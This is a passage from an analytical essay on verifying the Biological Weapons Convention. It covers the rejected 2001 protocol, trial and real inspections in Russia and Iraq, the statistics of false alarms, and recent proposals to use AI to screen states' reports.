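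They also dispute his description of that treaty. Small producers do not have to declare their plants, nor do companies that could make a listed chemical but do not. Iraq made its chemical agents when it needed them, by varying methods, so its plants need not have looked as distinctive as Mahley suggested. Inspectors do not visit every plant regularly. The treaty sorts the chemicals of concern into three lists, with the most dangerous on the first. For 2000, its inspectors planned enough inspections to cover 70 per cent of the sites handling chemicals on the first list, 38 per cent of those for the second, 8 per cent of those for the third, and 0.1 per cent of about 5,500 other chemical plants.

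Pearson and colleagues estimated that random visits under the protocol would have reached 3.6 per cent of declared sites, assuming 2,500 sites worldwide and the maximum of 90 visits, or 2.4 per cent at the minimum of 60. They compared this with inspection rates for Schedule 3 and other chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The comparison favours the draft because it leaves out the plants handling the most dangerous substances. Chemical inspectors concentrated on those plants, whereas the protocol's staff would have picked sites at random. The figures refute Mahley's claim about regular inspections of every plant, but his point about where each treaty directs its effort is reasonable.

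### Company secrets and biodefence

Experience with the chemical treaty counts against Mahley's argument about company secrets. In the same testimony of September 2000, he said that the country had not lost sensitive information through chemical inspections at American military and commercial sites, and that he was confident such information in biology could be protected equally well by the time a protocol took effect. By July 2001 he was arguing that the draft's safeguards could not protect trade secrets in biology because they were too varied. Rosenberg notes, however, that the draft was less intrusive than the chemical treaty and contained more safeguards.

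The companies themselves said little about the composite text. According to Rosenberg, they worried mainly about protecting the microbial strains they owned, and the draft's ban on sampling during visits resolved that concern. She reports that American trade associations were "lying low" and had taken no position on the text, while European drug companies, often part of the same multinationals, had helped their governments develop policies in favour of a protocol. Rosenberg is not a neutral witness, since she supported the draft and accused American officials of hiding behind industry. But Mahley himself recalls that drug companies gave the protocol lukewarm support at best, which does not suggest a campaign against it either. The evidence that the draft threatened American companies comes mainly from officials speaking on their behalf.

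Some of those officials misdescribed the draft. Three days after the rejection, Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, told CNN that it would let Libyan and Iraqi inspectors into American drug companies. Pearson and colleagues replied that the new organisation's staff would make the visits, and that the draft gave no government the right to send its own inspectors.

The risk to biodefence is harder to assess. Pearson and colleagues cited an article in the draft that protected every state's right to do defensive research, but Mahley feared disclosure, not a ban. The draft's limits on what states had to reveal are a better answer to his concern. Smaller defence sites would not have had to submit full declarations, and the others would have reported their stocks of listed agents only in broad ranges, such as 10 to 50 grams. Other countries with biodefence programmes accepted these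 terms. The United States had the largest programme and perhaps the most to lose, but outsiders could not check how much. Whitehair and Brugger reported that, according to a State Department official, the government's review had found 37 problems with the draft. Rosenberg complained that officials had not published the details.

### American changes to the draft

Rosenberg, like Borrie, accused Washington of weakening the draft and then rejecting it as weak. American negotiators had insisted on exemptions for biodefence sites, she wrote, and in 2001 they opposed declarations of any production plants except vaccine plants. Officials then complained that the draft missed relevant sites. She also held the United States responsible for the ban on sampling during visits, for the host's control over access, and for softening the stated purpose of random visits from confirming that declarations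 were accurate to "increasing confidence" in their consistency.

Pearson and colleagues found similar requests in American working papers of February 2001. One would have restricted teams investigating an outbreak or alleged attack to viewing buildings from the outside, and another would have let the host refuse samples. Five months later Mahley objected to other countries' attempts to restrict investigations of outbreaks.

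This record undermines his criticism of particular gaps in the draft. It does less damage to his general argument that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information. If that is true, the American amendments did not ruin a draft that would otherwise have worked. But they make it harder to explain why the United States spent six years negotiating the details.

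According to Tucker, Littlewood thought the draft was weaker than some of its supporters suggested but stronger than many of its critics claimed, and that it would have been a substantial improvement on the existing exchange of information. The provisions on visits support his view, since the visits would have been too few and too closely controlled by the host to catch many violators or do industry much harm. Tucker also described the procedures for investigations as surprisingly robust. That is fair for investigations of alleged attacks, which would have gone ahead unless the council voted against them, but too generous for investigations of suspected weapons plants, which would have needed a majority in favour.

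## What trial and real inspections show about verification

Much of the argument over the composite text was about what inspectors would learn inside a laboratory or vaccine plant. By 2001 governments had some relevant experience. American officials had rehearsed inspections at home, British and American experts had visited part of the Soviet weapons programme, and UN teams had spent years searching Iraq.

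### The American mock inspections

Between 1994 and 1996 the United States sent practice teams to vaccine plants, university and medical school laboratories, and its own biodefence sites. According to Zelicoff, the inspectors did not know the sites or their staff beforehand. Each team combined industrial microbiologists, laboratory scientists, weapons experts and interpreters, as a real inspection team would. The exercises ranged from general visits, meant to build confidence or check a declaration, to investigations of alleged production or use of weapons.

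Zelicoff reports that only the investigations of alleged use were robust enough to establish whether a violation had occurred. Visits meant to build confidence and check declarations "failed miserably", and inspectors left legal sites less sure of their legality than when they arrived. He gives three reasons. Lawful vaccine and drug production looks much like weapons production. Even small laboratories rarely keep central records of their organisms, so honest declarations contain mistakes that look like lies. And working practices vary so much between sites that inspectors cannot easily tell what is unusual.

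This summary comes from Zelicoff, a delegate who opposed visits. He does not give the number of inspections, explain how the teams' confidence was measured, or mention whether any site had simulated a violation. Without simulated violations, the exercises could show how often inspectors wrongly suspect a compliant site, but not how often they detect a violation. He concedes that the trials were "far from exhaustive". He also writes that most American agencies wanted to release the results, but one official on the National Security Council staff held them back until late in the negotiations. Other governments therefore had little time to examine them.

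Two of his three reasons also suggest remedies. International staff could help laboratories correct their declarations, which was one purpose of the visits in the draft protocol, and inspectors who saw many sites over several years would learn what was normal. *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits* (Pearson, 1997) finds this second idea throughout the VEREX papers, in which declarations, publications and site records were expected to build up a picture of a country's ordinary biological work. Single visits by newly assembled teams could not test whether this would work.

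Zelicoff says that no other country ran scientifically controlled trials. Britain did run at least one practice visit, using a simulated declaration, and described it to the Ad Hoc Group in *Use of a simulated declaration format in a practice visit* (1997). British negotiators continued to support visits, so they evidently did not share his conclusion.

### The visits to Russia, America and Britain

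In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the secret Soviet programme, defected to Britain. Because of what he revealed, the American and British leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited their experts to visit. In *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), David Kelly, a British weapons inspector, described what followed.

In January 1991 a joint team visited four institutes run by Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that worked on weapons. Long negotiations over the terms of the visit had given the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox. Senior officials then contradicted them but could not adequately explain why the virus was there.

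A joint statement of September 1992 formalized the visits and gave each government access to the others' non-military biological sites at about a day's notice. At three Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, the teams found evidence of activity since 1975, when the convention took effect, including large-scale production in hardened buildings and room for weapons-filling lines. They also found safety features far beyond what the sites' current work required.

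Kelly credits the process with confirming Pasechnik's account and encouraging President Yeltsin to admit in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. But the visitors never entered a military site, and Russia used narrow legal definitions of a site to keep them out of neighbouring organisations. They found no conclusive evidence. The talks lapsed after April 1996, when Washington left a letter from the Russian foreign minister unanswered. In 2002 Western experts still disagreed about whether the Russian programme was running, dormant or beyond revival.

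The successes depended heavily on defectors. The team chose the first four institutes because Pasechnik knew them well, and a second defector, who had helped host the visitors, later confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived them. The visits are therefore good evidence that inspectors can test a detailed accusation, even against an uncooperative host, but much weaker evidence that random visits would find a programme nobody suspected.

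Russia insisted on visiting Western sites in return. In March 1994 its experts went to Evans Medical in Liverpool, which they suspected of making anthrax. The company had in fact packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. Kelly writes that the company, helped by advisers from two ministries, handled the requests for access comfortably and demonstrated that it had never done prohibited work. He does not record whether the Russians agreed. The visit is still a counterexample to Zelicoff's finding, but the company had an advantage over the sites in the American trials because it knew what it was accused of.

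The visits to two Pfizer sites in the United States went less smoothly. The company feared for its trade secrets and let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. Kelly thought the visits probably did not harm Pfizer's business, but he believed that the anger of the company, and later of the American drug industry's trade association, contributed to the rejection of the protocol in 2001. If he is right, the industry had influence even though, as Rosenberg reported, it was silent about the composite text. Its views may have been well known in Washington by then.

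### Iraq

The UN Special Commission, which the Security Council created in 1991 to disarm Iraq, had powers that no ordinary treaty would give. Its inspectors could enter any suspected site without notice, and Iraq had no right to withhold documents. Zelicoff argues that even these powers were not enough, because each of the commission's heads regretted its failure to reveal the full extent of the biological programme. Pearson, by contrast, drew on the commission's experience to argue for routine visits.

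The history supports part of each argument. Inspectors visited Iraq's main production plant in 1991 but did not establish what it was for, and Iraq denied for four years that it had made biological weapons. By early 1995 the inspectors had traced imports that Iraq could not explain, and in July Iraq admitted producing biological agents. It admitted putting them into weapons only in August, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons industries, defected. The inspectors supervised the plant's destruction in 1996.

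Sceptics can fairly point out that teams with unlimited access took four years, so staff on the draft protocol's two-day visits would have learned far less. But Zelicoff's complaint is about the programme's extent, and the inspectors established that Iraq had a programme, largely by checking its story against trade records. They also forced Iraq's first admission before Kamel defected. For a treaty, discovering that a violation exists matters more than listing every part of it. It is harder to say whether inspectors could do this in a country that had not just lost a war.

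### Dual use and small scale

Zelicoff explains the difficulty by comparing biology with the subjects of other arms control treaties. Inspectors can count missiles, and instruments can detect atmospheric nuclear explosions and measure the size of underground ones. Most chemical weapons agents do not occur in nature, but most biological agents do. The equipment for growing biological agents also has so many peaceful uses that, according to Lewis (2026) in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, negotiators once considered restricting breweries.

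Ward adds that a state needs so little agent that it does not have to keep a stockpile for inspectors to find. Most of what inspectors see is therefore consistent with innocence, and failing to find a weapon does not prove that a state has none.

Supporters of verification reply that inspectors should ask whether a site makes sense for its stated purpose. Under the convention, material is lawful only if its purpose is peaceful. Analysts call this rule the general purpose criterion, and CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) says it is widely recognised as the key to understanding how to verify the ban. A state must therefore be able to give a peaceful explanation for what it has, and inspectors can test that explanation. In Russia, they did so by noticing that the buildings did not fit the stated work. The method is less useful at a busy commercial plant, where most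 of the explanation would be true even if the owner were cheating.

### How much certainty is enough

The United States applied a standard that Zelicoff calls "more probable than not". The protocol's measures would count as verification only if they had at least a 50 per cent chance of identifying a violation before anyone deployed or used the weapons. He complains that no other government discussed this standard in detail.

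Zelicoff preferred a protocol with investigations and no visits, but his own evidence from the American trials, if sound, implies that this protocol would have failed the American test too. The only procedure that passed the trials was the investigation of alleged use, which begins after the alleged attack. It could help to identify an attacker, and the prospect of that might deter one, but it could not give the early warning that the standard required.

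Others thought the protocol should make cheating riskier and more expensive. Ward reports that the Clinton administration accepted this view in the 1990s, concluding that a protocol could help deter violations even if it fell short of verification. On this view, a government weighs what it hopes to gain from a weapon against the expense of hiding the work, plus the damage it would suffer if exposed multiplied by the probability of exposure. If that damage would be ten times the expected gain, a 10 per cent chance of exposure cancels the gain, even before counting the expense of hiding. This standard can therefore justify measures that would usually miss a violator.

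But inspections deter a government only if it expects others to act on what they expose, and Russia faced few consequences. Kelly writes that Western governments struggled to keep up the pressure because they had other business with Moscow that was more likely to succeed. In April 2002 the Bush administration refused to certify that Russia was complying with the convention. Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, notes that this held up an American programme to reduce the threat from Russia's weapons complex, so the penalty fell partly on the United States.

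The phrase "more probable than not" is also ambiguous. It can refer to the chance that inspectors catch a violator or to the chance that a site they suspect is illicit, and these can be very different. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 of 1,000 sites are illicit, and that inspectors who visit them all come to suspect 80 per cent of the illicit sites and 10 per cent of the lawful ones. They would suspect about 101 sites, of which fewer than 2 would be illicit. The visits would easily meet the American standard for catching violators, yet a suspected site would be more than 98 per cent likely to be lawful.

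Treating every flag as proof of a violation would produce about 100 false accusations, some of them useful to hostile governments. A flag can instead start an inquiry, in which inspectors ask questions, study records and perhaps return. The table uses the same error rates for each further check and assumes that the checks are independent.

| Stage | Illicit sites flagged | Lawful sites flagged | Share of flags that are right |
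|---|---|---|---|
| One visit to each of 1,000 sites | 1.6 | 99.8 | 1.6% |
| Second check of the flagged sites | 1.3 | 10.0 | 11% |
| Third check of those still flagged | 1.0 | 1.0 | 51% |
| One visit to each of 10 sites picked on good intelligence, 2 of them illicit | 1.6 | 0.8 | 67% |

After three checks, a site still under suspicion is about as likely to be illicit as legitimate, but inspectors have wrongly cleared about half of the illicit sites. Real checks would be less accurate because they would not be independent. A laboratory with untidy records will look suspicious each time, and a good cover story that deceives inspectors once may deceive them again.

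Choosing the right sites at the start helps more than checking repeatedly. With reliable intelligence, a single visit to each of ten sites gives better odds of detecting a violation than three rounds of checks on a thousand. This helps explain why the visits to Russia, guided by Pasechnik's information, achieved more than one would expect from the American trials. It also supports Zelicoff's preference for investigating specific allegations. But someone has to make the allegation, and routine declarations and visits are one way for governments without large intelligence services to notice that something is wrong.

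### New tools and the AI proposal

Several groups have since returned to verification. In 2022 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published a report on it by James Revill and colleagues, including Borrie and Richard Lennane, an Australian diplomat who had also taken part in the Ad Hoc Group. In *BWC Article X* (2025), Shearer, Vahey and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security look instead to peaceful cooperation as a source of assurance. They point out that without a protocol each state decides for itself what Article X requires. Cooperation could let governments learn something about one another's laboratories without making an accusation, although a state with a secret programme would choose which laboratories took part.

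On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise because the US government had resisted talks on verification for more than two decades. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan.

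Officials gave more detail on 15 December, at a lunchtime event during the parties' annual meeting in Geneva. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments complete their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification again in his last paragraph but did not connect it to AI. The Trench adds that the speakers avoided questions about how to make such a system effective and keep people's confidence in it. Most of the uses DiNanno listed would be helpful, but together they did not amount to a verification system.

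The Nuclear Threat Initiative welcomed Trump's speech. It had already recommended using AI to look for signs of illicit weapons work and was planning a pilot project. It also wants an international assessment of each country's compliance, modelled on outside experts' reviews of countries' readiness for health emergencies. Such an assessment could reveal weak laws and poor reporting, but it would depend on the country's cooperation.

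The most specific proposal is in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* Software would compare the annual reports with scientific papers, budgets, patents and purchases, and look for sudden changes, such as a laboratory that stops publishing. A human analyst would review each flag. If the flagged activity still looked odd, governments could ask the state concerned to explain, using the consultations that Article V of the convention already allows. The article suggests a voluntary one-year trial, judged partly by how many questions the flags prompted and how many of those the states resolved.

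Under this design, a flag starts an inquiry, but false alarms remain a problem. Software that screened 1,000 sites with the error rates above would produce the same hundred or so flags, only faster and more cheaply. The flags would also be unevenly distributed. Of the 113 states that submitted annual reports, 74 kept them restricted, so a system that relied on public data would mostly examine the more open states. A government could reduce its chance of being flagged by publishing less, although the reports are meant to increase openness.

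Evidence gathered from a distance can also mislead. Lewis cites a drug factory in Sudan that the United States bombed in 1998 after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons. He describes the suspected weapons as biological, but the American allegation concerned chemical weapons. The case still shows the danger of acting on such evidence alone, and it supports inspections because a team on the ground could have checked the factory first.

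AI might therefore improve the choice of sites, which the invented figures suggest would bring the largest gain. But it cannot give inspectors the right to enter those sites, and neither does Article V, which only obliges states to consult one another. Dando and Whitby expect that an effective convention will probably need declarations, visits and inspections similar to those under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

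Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, agreed that AI alone could not fill the gap, but urged diplomats to use Trump's interest before it faded. He was encouraged that Russia had called the idea "brilliant". Less than two weeks after his article appeared, Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting, which ended after a day.

In February 2026, according to CBW Events, delegates to the Working Group agreed that the 2027 review conference should set up a further group on compliance and verification. The United States wanted that group to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include Article X's promise of peaceful cooperation. CBW Events reported that when the August session opened, the only working paper was from Iran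 and concerned attacks on peaceful laboratories, not AI or verification.
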